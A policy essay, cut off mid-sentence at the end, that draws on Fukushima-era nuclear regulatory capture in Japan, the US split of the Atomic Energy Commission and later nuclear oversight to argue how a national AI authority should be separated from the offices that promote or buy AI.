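When NISA planned a new regulation, it asked the operators what they intended to do. Regulators can reasonably ask companies whether a rule is workable, and almost all do, but the commission objected to what NISA did with the answers. In the commission's clearest example, NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant) because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write a report explaining why this was reasonable.

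The official file would therefore have contained a technical justification from the industry for a decision NISA had already made. An outsider who read only the report could easily have mistaken that justification for the basis of the decision. NISA did not hand over the evidence despite several requests from the commission, which had to use parliament's legal powers to get it.

#### Earthquakes

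The original design of the first reactors at Fukushima Daiichi allowed for shaking of 265 gal, about 27% of the acceleration of gravity. In 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) tightened its earthquake guide, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) told operators to check their existing plants against it.

In March 2008, TEPCO sent NISA an interim report that found Unit 5 of the plant safe at 600 gal. NISA accepted the report the next year, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other items important to safety. TEPCO filed similarly limited reports on the other five units in June 2009, when the final reports were due. The company then moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing but allowed the delay. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3.

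NISA's legal powers were also weak. Japan had no "back-fitting" rule requiring old plants to meet new standards. NISA could require a study of an old reactor, but it had no such rule with which to enforce the result. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, later co-wrote *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), which notes this gap and blames the regulators, the ministries and the government together for never creating the rule.

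#### Tsunamis

The main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps that helped cool the reactors stood at about 4 metres. The tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the main site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a smaller wave could disable the pumps and damage a core.

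NISA gave no specific instructions for dealing with either danger. It asked operators to reconsider their tsunami assumptions, but it kept no records of these requests or of its evaluations, and it didn't tell the public about them. To estimate the height of future waves, NISA relied on a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which it adopted without checking that it was valid. The electric companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method.

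The best defence of NISA and TEPCO is that scientists disagreed about the danger. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report by the government's investigation committee, reviews what seismologists believed before 2011. In 2002, a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. Some seismologists agreed, others expected such earthquakes only in particular areas, and hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake.

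The government weakened the warning. At the request of the Cabinet Office's disaster management division, the research body added a preface about the limits of its data. In 2006, the council that planned for disasters left this type of earthquake out of its discussion of countermeasures. TEPCO estimated the chance of a wave higher than the plant was designed to withstand at about one in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high.

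A yearly chance of one in 10,000 adds up to about 0.4% over 40 years of operation. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the wave would do to the plant, which was much less disputed than its likelihood. NISA and TEPCO had both heard that it could black out the plant. They could have moved some generators to higher ground or made them watertight without first settling the argument about the Japan Trench.

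#### Severe accidents

A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's design can handle and damages the reactor core. In 1991, an NSC panel decided that operators should prepare for these accidents using their own technical judgement. In 2007, IAEA reviewers found that Japan still had no legal rules on severe accidents, because officials considered the plants safe enough already. The regulator had instead "strongly requested" voluntary measures from operators.

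The operators' severe-accident measures covered human error and other internal causes, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Some emergency equipment was weaker than the equipment for normal operation, even though operators would need it only in a serious accident. When the regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the Federation of Electric Power Companies lobbied them to slow down. According to the commission, the companies feared lawsuits and wanted to avoid changes that would interrupt the operation of existing reactors.

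NISA also failed to pass on a useful foreign precaution. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had told TEPCO about these measures and TEPCO had adopted them. TEPCO's own inquiry made a similar point, though TEPCO had an interest in shifting some of the blame to NISA.

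### What the inquiries found

The Diet, Japan's parliament, created NAIIC by law in October 2011. It was the first independent commission of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. Nuclear Engineering International lists its ten members as two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a local resident, a businessperson and a journalist. Over six months they held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, visited nuclear plants nine times and collected 10,633 survey responses from evacuees. They opened all 19 meetings to the public and broadcast all but the first online.

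The parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima accident concluded that it was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators as "a mockery". In its view, this was regulatory capture, and renaming the agencies or replacing their staff would not fix it. The commission wanted a new regulator, supervised by parliament and independent of politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators.

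Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set up one of the three other major inquiries, a committee led by Yotaro Hatamura, an expert on accidents. A private think tank ran another, and TEPCO ran the third. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares all four inquiries and finds that each sponsor distrusted the others. The Liberal Democratic Party, for instance, feared that Kan would use his committee to blame the party's earlier governments for promoting nuclear power.

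| Inquiry | Evidence and powers | Main explanation for poor preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (NAIIC) | 1,167 people; could call on parliament's power to obtain documents | Collusion between regulators, government and operators |
| Government committee | Almost 800 interviews, with hearings closed to the public; no legal power to compel | TEPCO's failures and regulators without enough capacity |
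| Private inquiry | More than 300 people; TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | A long-standing "safety myth", thin resources and confused responsibilities |
| TEPCO | About 600 employees and company records | A tsunami that nobody could have anticipated |

The government committee was gentler than the opposition had feared. It firmly blamed TEPCO but found the government's emergency preparations reasonable to some extent, given how the administration worked. Its main criticism of the regulators seems to have been that they lacked the size, technical knowledge and authority to stand up to the operators. It did not discuss the close ties between officials and companies, but it recommended separating the new regulator from the promotion of nuclear power.

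Hatamura's committee could not force anyone to cooperate, and some of NAIIC's best evidence of collusion came from documents that NISA had been reluctant to release. The committee's silence about collusion is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Its point about capacity still holds, and is supported by the private inquiry, which found that the utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies overseeing them, and that the civil service discouraged officials from specialising.

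NAIIC probably had less support for its suggestion that the earthquake itself had damaged vital equipment in Unit 1. The other three inquiries thought the evidence pointed to the tsunami alone. All four wanted further inspection, since radiation kept investigators away from the equipment. TEPCO changed its position the most. In late 2012 and early 2013, after public criticism, it repudiated many of its claims about responsibility and accepted that it had been negligent.

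### Was it really capture?

The dispute over severe-accident rules comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test of deliberate action by the industry, because the regulators were moving towards a stricter policy and the companies lobbied to delay it. The earthquake checks are a less certain case, because although TEPCO caused the delay, NISA may have accepted it out of weakness or sympathy, or because there was no back-fitting law. The NSC's fear of alarming residents does not meet the test, since the pressure came from the state's own plans.

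The IAEA reviewers had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" the operators instead of listening to them, and that it made many detailed decisions itself. A captured agency would be unlikely to behave like that all the time. NISA may have been strict about equipment and paperwork, where a finding meant a repair, and lenient where a finding could put the future of existing reactors in doubt. If so, a count of its inspections or orders would have overstated how tough it was.

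Kurokawa offered another explanation in his preface to the commission's English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have acted the same way.

Nobuo Ikeda runs a Japanese think tank and thinks the commission exaggerated the dangers of radiation. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, he points out that the phrase “Made in Japan” is missing from the Japanese version of the preface, in which Kurokawa wrote about economic growth, long rule by a single party and regulatory capture. Ikeda agrees that the government had been captured. But he notes that lobbying in the United States is more intense, and that if the cause lay in Japanese culture, nuclear plants elsewhere could be considered safe.

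Japanese officials often retire into senior jobs at companies or public bodies, a custom known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Daniel Aldrich, a researcher at Purdue University, made the related objection in Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* that this was common in countries with large bureaucracies. The United States had also combined promotion and regulation in its Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the government broke it up after the 2010 BP oil spill.

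Ikeda and Aldrich have the stronger argument. Culture may help explain why so few people inside NISA objected, but it cannot explain why an American agency with a similar structure had similar problems. By 2018, Kurokawa had partly come round to his critics' view, writing with Ninomiya that groupthink and collusion could form in many parts of the world. A government designing an AI authority should assume that they could form in its own country.

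### The international review of 2007

Four years before the accident, Japan invited the IAEA to review NISA. Ten experts from nine countries, most of them senior regulators, spent June 25 to 30, 2007, in Japan with a small IAEA staff. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led the team. They had NISA's self-assessment, its documents and the results of a preparatory visit in February, and they interviewed staff and watched an inspection at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

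The reviewers applied an IAEA standard that requires a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes nuclear technology. They concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", the energy agency to which it formally belonged. Their only suggestion on the subject was that Japan could make this independence clearer in its law in future.

The IAEA reviewers judged NISA independent of the energy agency, but they did not say that it was independent of METI. On the same page, they noted that METI as a whole promoted nuclear energy, that NISA's powers came from the METI minister and that the minister had to resolve any conflict in favour of safety. They described no occasion on which NISA had forced the ministry to accept something it disliked. They seem to have given a good deal of weight to formal rules and to what officials told them.

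After the accident, some people remembered the IAEA's 2007 review as tougher than it was. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA's 2011 call for regulatory independence and clear roles repeated its 2007 advice. The 2007 team did ask Japan to clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC, which overlapped, but it said the existing arrangement already met the standard for independence.

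The team was more critical of inspections. It recommended that inspectors be free to enter plants, interview people and see documents at any time. The law allowed full inspections only during fixed periods, and access at other times sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team also suggested that NISA do more about severe accidents. But none of the five items it listed as most urgent concerned METI or severe accidents. It also praised NISA's programme of meetings with industry as best practice, including those between NISA's head and the presidents of the power companies. NAIIC later found relations between the same organisations far too cosy.

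The review's format helps explain why the team missed so much. The IAEA describes these missions as a way for regulators to learn from each other and as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The host asks for the review, agrees on its scope and supplies much of the evidence. The experts are also colleagues of the people they assess. By June 2011, for example, Lacoste chaired the IAEA's commission on safety standards, and its Japanese member was NISA's deputy head. Nothing suggests that Lacoste or anyone else acted in bad faith, but a reviewer who expects to work with the host for years has a reason to soften criticism.

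Japan was also free to ignore the advice. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said the 2007 team had raised the problem with inspections but Japan never acted on it. His account appears in *IAEA* (2016), an Associated Press report on a later mission to the regulator that replaced NISA in 2012. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) noted that the government had not applied for the follow-up review either. It contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the nuclear regulator responded to an incident at the Barsebäck plant by asking outsiders to examine the agency and then carrying out their advice.

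A favourable review by foreign experts can therefore be very weak evidence that a regulator is independent. Before relying on such a review of an AI authority, other governments should find out who chose its scope, whether the reviewers could demand documents, and which part of the state they compared the authority with.

### Warning signs before 2011

There were several public signs that NISA would struggle to force an unwelcome change on the industry, though an outsider could not have predicted the date or size of the earthquake. Many of these signs appear in the same IAEA report that found NISA effectively independent.

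| Sign in Japan | When an outsider could have seen it | What to check in an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| The minister responsible for promoting nuclear power signed reactor licences | From 2001 | Who can approve or hold back a declaration |
| Workers, rather than inspectors, exposed TEPCO's falsified records | 2002 | How many serious breaches the authority has found itself |
| Disaster planners left out a tsunami risk that government researchers had raised | 2002 and 2006 | Whether expert warnings disappear from later official documents |
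| The bodies that reviewed reactor licences had never ended up in disagreement | 2007 peer review | Whether there is any record of dissent |
| Severe-accident measures were voluntary | 2007 peer review | Which important duties are only requests |
| Inspectors had full powers only at set times | 2007 peer review | Whether inspectors need the lab's goodwill |
| An earthquake exceeded a plant's design level | July 2007 | What the authority does when events prove an assumption wrong |
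| The final earthquake reports were overdue | After June 2009 | What happens when a lab misses a deadline |

The July 2007 earthquake was perhaps the most dramatic sign. It struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, about three weeks after the IAEA team's visit, and caused a fire, a radiation leak and a shutdown. The IAEA found that the shaking had "very significantly exceeded" the level the plant was designed for, the news agency Trend reported. It also found no significant damage to the parts that mattered most for nuclear safety. This was reassuring, but officials had also learned that their estimates of natural hazards could be badly wrong.

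Japan's licensing system relied on a double check, in which the NSC and another commission gave their opinions on NISA's work before the minister decided. The IAEA reviewers recorded that no conflicting positions had emerged so far, because the bodies had always reached a consensus. That may mean the applications were good. But after years of difficult technical decisions, someone should also have asked for the drafts and checked whether the commissions had ever changed anything.

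Signs like these are easy to list after an accident. Regulators in countries that never had one would probably show some of them too, and placing a safety agency inside an economic ministry does not by itself cause a meltdown. Better evidence comes from how a regulator responds when it is tested, for example by a missed deadline, a warning or an event that proves an assumption wrong. NISA faced several such tests between 2002 and 2009, and TEPCO could usually carry on much as before.

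Outsiders had no access to some of the worst evidence. NISA kept no minutes of its discussions about tsunamis, and the papers on station blackout came out only after the accident, when parliament demanded them.

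## Separating the authority from the offices that promote and buy AI

After the Fukushima accident, Japan took responsibility for reactor safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had made a similar change in 1975. Both countries wanted functional separation, which means keeping the staff who check an activity apart from the offices that promote, fund or carry it out. A government setting up a national AI authority faces the same problem when it decides where in the state to place the authority.

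### Five possible homes for the authority

| Location | Sponsor interest it removes | Sponsor interest it leaves | Effect on access and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or technology ministry | Some of the military's influence | Growth, exports, investment, sometimes shares | Good contacts with labs, and engineers are easier to hire |
| Security agency | Much of the pressure for growth and exports | Military and intelligence reliance on the models | Can see secret work but publish little of it |
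| Head of government's office | Loyalty to a single ministry | Prestige, and whatever else the leader cares about | Can get answers from any ministry, but staff may leave with the leader |
| Independent commission | Day-to-day instructions from ministers | The government's hold on appointments, money and the law | Needs its own experts and a legal right to see secret files |
| Body answering to parliament | Control by the cabinet | Members' interest in local jobs and national success | Can demand documents, but often lacks engineers and powers over companies |

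Putting the authority in a trade or technology ministry leaves most of the sponsor conflict in place, because a ministry that helps labs with exports, land or grants wants them to succeed. It is still the easy choice because the ministry already knows the labs, and the labs have a reason to cooperate with officials whose colleagues can help them.

A security agency has staff with clearances and can test whether a model helps attackers, but it is also a likely customer of the AI labs. Foreign governments would have a further reason to doubt its reports, because misleading them is part of its ordinary work.

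In 2023 Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became UK AISI, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Reporting to them probably helped it recruit researchers and get the labs' attention quickly, but it also tied the taskforce to the two politicians who had most publicly promised that Britain would lead in AI.

An independent commission makes decisions under its own statute, and ministers cannot simply overrule it. National audit offices are the usual model for a body that answers to parliament. Audit offices are good at getting documents from government departments, but parliament would have to give a body based on this model new powers before it could enter a lab's data centre.

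A government can use the inventory of interests to decide where to place the authority. For each of the largest interests, it can rule out any office that would bear the loss if that interest were harmed. If the government's main tie to the labs is military, moving the authority from the defence ministry to the trade ministry could help a good deal, but much less if the trade ministry also held shares in the labs' suppliers.

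### The split of the US Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC as regulator, the government had a virtual monopoly on atomic energy and gave priority to military uses. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that from then on the AEC had to make weapons, develop civilian nuclear power and keep it safe.

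The AEC did regulate, but *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), an official history, describes the agency's wish to avoid inflexible rules that would hold back the industry. According to a later volume available from the NRC, weapons and promotion took up most of the AEC's attention and resources.

In 1956 a group of companies asked to build the Fermi 1 reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway and at first kept the letter from the public. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

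The conflict also affected what the agency knew. The AEC division that developed reactors controlled much of the money for safety research, and by the late 1960s it was more interested in a new type of reactor than in the ones utilities were building. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about whether emergency cooling would work. An AI authority that borrowed its researchers from a promotional office could lose evidence in the same way, even if nobody suppressed any results, because the office might not fund the necessary experiments.

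By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to another NRC history. One reason was that the 1973 oil embargo had made Washington keen on a larger agency for energy research. Another was that a licence from a distrusted regulator did little to help a utility defend its plant in public.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that two agencies opened on January 19, 1975: the NRC, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

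The NRC (2014) later wrote that the United States had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry" by making this change. The agency is hardly neutral about its own creation, and the early results were mixed. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC. This isn't very surprising, since the NRC had started with the AEC's regulatory staff and much of its rulebook, and the 1974 law could not quickly change how those people thought about reactors.

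### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

Separation is also a treaty obligation for countries with civil nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, has 95 parties (IAEA, 2024). Article 8 requires each party to maintain "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and the work of any organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

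The word "utilization" extends the rule beyond offices that promote nuclear power to those that use it. An AI treaty with the same wording would separate the authority from both the ministry that tries to attract investors and a defence ministry that uses a lab's models for planning.

The weakness of Article 8 is that a government can claim to have separated two functions while keeping both in one ministry. Japan had already joined the Convention when it placed NISA inside METI in 2001. The Convention has no inspectors to object to such an arrangement. Its parties send each other reports and discuss them at regular meetings.

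An AI agreement could be more specific without being much longer. It could bar any office that funds a lab, holds its shares, buys its models or promotes its exports from appointing the authority's staff, setting the authority's budget or approving its declarations. Other states could check most of this against an organisation chart and a budget, which they could not do if the agreement only required separation to be "effective".

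### Japan's new regulator

Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012 and gave their work to a Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The government had wanted a weaker body, but two opposition parties, the Liberal Democrats and Komeito, revised the bill to create an Article 3 committee (Sawada 2012, *Easy Establishment of Japan’s Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won’t Be Permitted*). Such a committee belongs to a ministry on paper but makes binding decisions itself. The old Nuclear Safety Commission had mostly advisory powers.

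One stated purpose of the Act that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is to end the problems that arise when a single organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy (NRA, 2012, English version). Its chairman and four commissioners "exercise their authority independently". The NRA can write binding rules, send recommendations on nuclear safety to other parts of the government, and ask them what they did in response.

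Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is attached to the Ministry of the Environment. Han, Chin and colleagues thought this would reduce the pressure on the NRA, because that ministry was more neutral about nuclear power than the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) (*Post-Fukushima Reforms within the Japanese Nuclear Power Sector*). The NRA's *Outline of Nuclear Regulation of Japan* (2015) lists METI and the science ministry among the bodies that develop nuclear energy, and the environment ministry as responsible for cleaning up around Fukushima. Environment ministry officials could therefore see the cost of an accident in their own budget. They also have climate targets, which give them some interest in whether reactors run.

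#### Staff who cannot go back

*METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* (Sekine, February 2012) reported that 354 METI employees on loan to NISA, the old regulator, would fill more than 70% of the posts at the new one. If they expected to return to METI, they would still have reason to avoid angering it.

Officials therefore discussed a "no-return rule", but at that stage they planned to apply it to only seven senior posts out of 485. They feared that nobody would take a job at the agency if it meant giving up a ministry career. Sekine found that Japan had imposed a similar rule on senior staff when it separated its financial regulator from the Finance Ministry in 1998, but a senior official went back in 2009 despite the rule.

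The final law was stricter. It generally barred the regulator's staff from moving to offices that promote nuclear energy, although it allowed exceptions in the first five years. As officials had predicted, the rule made it harder to hire qualified people, according to advisers whose views JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported a few years later. In 2016, IAEA reviewers also told the NRA to work on attracting experienced staff.

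Regulators can find experienced people by borrowing them from industry. In January 2026 the anti-nuclear group CNIC complained that the NRA was increasingly doing this, and that some of the borrowed employees worked in its licensing departments. CNIC concedes in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that these employees are a small share of the 1,064 staff and may not handle applications from their own companies. An AI authority would face a worse shortage, because labs pay far more than governments do. Even if it banned staff from moving to the ministry that promotes AI, many of them might still hope to work for a lab.

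#### Open meetings

Japan's nuclear regulator holds its review meetings with power companies in public, streams them live and posts the documents and minutes online (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020, *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*). Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, believed companies would not dare make unreasonable requests in front of an audience.

In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a ten-year review of the accident, the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki (2026) argues that this went too far and that the NRA confused independence with isolation. He says it sets companies "homework" and marks it, giving them little chance to explain in public that a rule is impractical or that they know a safer way. He also cites press reports that commissioners settled a policy on volcanic ash with officials in private before discussing it at an open meeting, which, if accurate, means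 the meeting was partly for show.

Suzuki's criticism is fair about efficiency, but a regulator that had just replaced NISA could hardly have started with private talks. Although an AI authority could not stream meetings about a lab's training methods, it could keep full minutes of every contact with labs and ministries and let the international verifier read them in a secure room.

### The new regulator's record to 2026

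The NRA showed its independence early in two cases where the state had a stake. One was Monju, an experimental reactor owned by a government research agency that had repeatedly failed to carry out adequate safety measures. In 2015 the NRA questioned whether the agency should run Monju, and the government decided to close the reactor the next year, according to Katsuta and Suzuki.

The other case involved TEPCO, in which the state had taken a majority stake after the accident. In 2021, after security failures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the NRA issued a correction order that prevented TEPCO from restarting it. JAIF reported that the NRA's chairman also said the regulator itself had much to improve. The order stayed in force until December 2023, although TEPCO badly needed the income and METI was eager for the electricity. By contrast, NISA had let TEPCO push back its own earthquake deadline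 by years.

The NRA's first outright rejection took much longer. Japan Atomic Power Company wanted to restart Unit 2 at its Tsuruga plant, which may stand above an active fault. In January 2013 a senior NRA official gave the company a draft of the experts' fault report about a week before publication. The regulator removed him from his post, according to The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013). The NRA later discovered that the company had rewritten some of its drilling data, and the regulator twice suspended its review. In November 2024 it formally refused permission because the company could not show that the fault was inactive. The NRA required the company to prove that the site was safe, whereas the AEC had approved Fermi 1 without enough information.

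However, governments can get around an unyielding regulator by changing what it regulates. After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In February 2023, the NRA voted four to one to give up its role in that limit. JAIF reports that the limit moved into a law that METI administers, and that reactors can now run past 60 years because certain shutdown periods don't count toward it. The NRA still inspects old reactors for wear.

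Akira Ishiwatari, the commissioner in charge of earthquake reviews, cast the only vote against the change. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied that the NRA had yielded to the government and said it would not issue permits for deteriorating reactors (Claims Journal, 2023). His argument is reasonable, since a reactor's condition matters more than its age. But NRA and METI staff had discussed the change in private before the commissioners took it up, which is how NISA used to work.

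Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) made another concession in April 2026. Power companies have five years to build a backup control facility for use in a terrorist attack, and in 2020 one reactor had to shut down because its owner missed the deadline. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026) reports that the NRA has approved a plan to count the five years from when a reactor begins operating, rather than from when the regulator approves the construction plan. A reactor could then run for five years without the facility.

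#### The Hamaoka earthquake data

The most serious failure under the NRA's oversight was discovered at Hamaoka, a coastal plant in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu Electric Power applied to restart two of its reactors there in 2014 and 2015. To show that the reactors could withstand the shaking, the company had to simulate possible earthquakes and choose one set of seismic waves to represent each case.

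The company told the NRA that it generated 20 sets and picked the one closest to their average. In fact, its employees first picked the wave they wanted, then chose 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

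Suppose unselected simulations average 1,000 gal and an engineer would prefer 800. Out of several hundred runs, the engineer can probably find 19 that cluster around 800. Each of the 20 waves in the file comes from a genuine calculation, so an inspector who repeats any of them will get the same result. To prevent or detect this, the regulator has to fix the conditions of the 20 runs in advance or ask for every run the company made. An AI authority that lets a lab choose which test results to submit would be open to the same manipulation.

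World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the manipulation began by 2012 at the latest and that managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The NRA seems to have learned of it only from a whistleblower. After months of investigation, the NRA suspended the review in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew both applications, though it intends to apply again. In November it presented a reform plan to the industry minister (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

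An insider found what the regulator had missed, as with TEPCO's falsified records in 2002. Separation gave Japan a regulator willing to stop the review while the government was speeding up restarts, but for more than a decade the regulator had still depended on the company for its data.

An IAEA team arrived to review the NRA three weeks after Chubu first admitted the problem, and stayed from January 26 to February 6 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). In March, Japan's ambassador, Kaifu Atsushi, told the IAEA's board that the team had observed a highly independent regulator (*Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). The same kind of review had praised NISA, so the orders against TEPCO and Tsuruga are better evidence of the NRA's independence.

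### How a separation can come undone

Japan modelled its five-member commission on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*. Since 2025, the NRC has lost much of its own independence from the government.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. In May he signed four orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to take account of the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

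Another of the May orders came closer to reversing the 1974 split by putting the office that promotes nuclear technology back in charge of deciding whether some reactors are safe. It directed the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, to authorise at least three privately built test reactors without an NRC licence. By August the department had chosen 11 projects.

When the federal government shut down that October, the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on its priorities, which were essential safety functions and tasks under Executive Order 14300. Its notice saying so appeared above Wellock and Boyle's history of how Congress had separated the regulator from the promoters.

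Supporters of the changes have a case. The NRC had become slow and expensive, and very few new American reactors had started up since the mid-1990s. In 2024 Congress had already told the agency, with bipartisan support, to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. Even under a deadline, the NRC can still refuse a licence.

But the president made these changes without repealing the Energy Reorganization Act, so someone who checked only the statute would still find a separate commission. A foreign government that relies on an AI authority should therefore ask for notice of any order that changes the authority's deadlines, its mission or the list of projects outside its jurisdiction. The treaty could require this notice.

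### The navy that regulates itself

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is evidence that separation is not always necessary. It designs, buys, operates and regulates the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and it needs no licence from the NRC. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not apply either, because it covers only civil power plants on land. The programme reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Much of its data is secret, but a serious release of radiation would have been hard to hide from every port the ships visit.

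Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982, personally interviewed officers who wanted to serve in it. His successors have had eight-year terms, much longer than most military postings, and direct access to the heads of both the Navy and the Energy Department. The programme's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report to its director rather than to the managers they watch, which is a form of separation inside the organisation. Experts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have also reviewed the programme's new reactor designs.

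The Navy's incentives probably matter just as much. Its crews sleep near the reactors, and one bad accident could close foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet, so the Navy would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. It also has no shareholders and doesn't have to sell electricity at a competitive price.

Self-regulation can't be the explanation, because it failed elsewhere. The Soviet navy also supervised its own reactors and had several deadly accidents, including one in 1985 that killed ten people during refuelling. The Energy Department long regulated its own nuclear weapons plants. By the late 1980s, their safety and pollution problems were so severe that Congress created an outside board to oversee them. The FBI raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats, in 1989.

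The naval example is a poor model for AI declarations. If a lab understates a training run, the main losers may be foreign states, so the lab's sponsor lacks the Navy's reason to be strict. The naval programme also has to keep reactors safe, but it doesn't have to convince a rival that it is telling the truth. Countries that admit American nuclear ships accept assurances without seeing the designs, but most of them are allies. An AI authority should copy the Navy's technical skill and long tenures, but look elsewhere for a way to convince rivals.

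### Where the AI bodies sit now

#### The United States

CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, a trade ministry with an unusually wide range of interests. Commerce runs a programme to promote American AI exports. It negotiated the government's purchase of Intel shares and holds them. It also controls exports, which gives it power over the labs that CAISI tests.

The department used that power on June 12, 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that Washington now has a licensing system in practice. The episode shows that Commerce can be harsh with a lab, but not that it is independent, since the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. It may also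 make other labs more careful about what they show CAISI, because a company that volunteers a worrying test result cannot be sure that the result will stay with the testers.

The government has given another part of the work to a security agency. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, sets up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Participating labs may have to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

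*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that research centres such as MITRE, which work under long-term government contracts, should assess the models first. This would reduce the risk of capture because the centres take no money from AI developers. But the Pentagon sponsors the centres the article names and also buys the labs' models, so the additional assessment would come from people who depend on the same customer as the labs.

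The NSA arrangement may suit its purpose of warning the American government about dangerous hacking tools. But it would be a poor basis for an international declaration, because other states could not see the test or the threshold, and the agency applying them would have an interest in using the model.

#### Europe, Britain and China

The EU AI Office is in the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also promotes European AI and helps to fund large computing centres, so on paper the office has much the same problem as CAISSI. It has two advantages over CAISSI: the AI Act gives it legal powers to demand information, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to risks. Most of the labs it supervises are also American, so the Commission has less to lose from a critical report on them. How the office treats Mistral will be a better test, especially if the Commission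 is paying for the computers on which Mistral trains.

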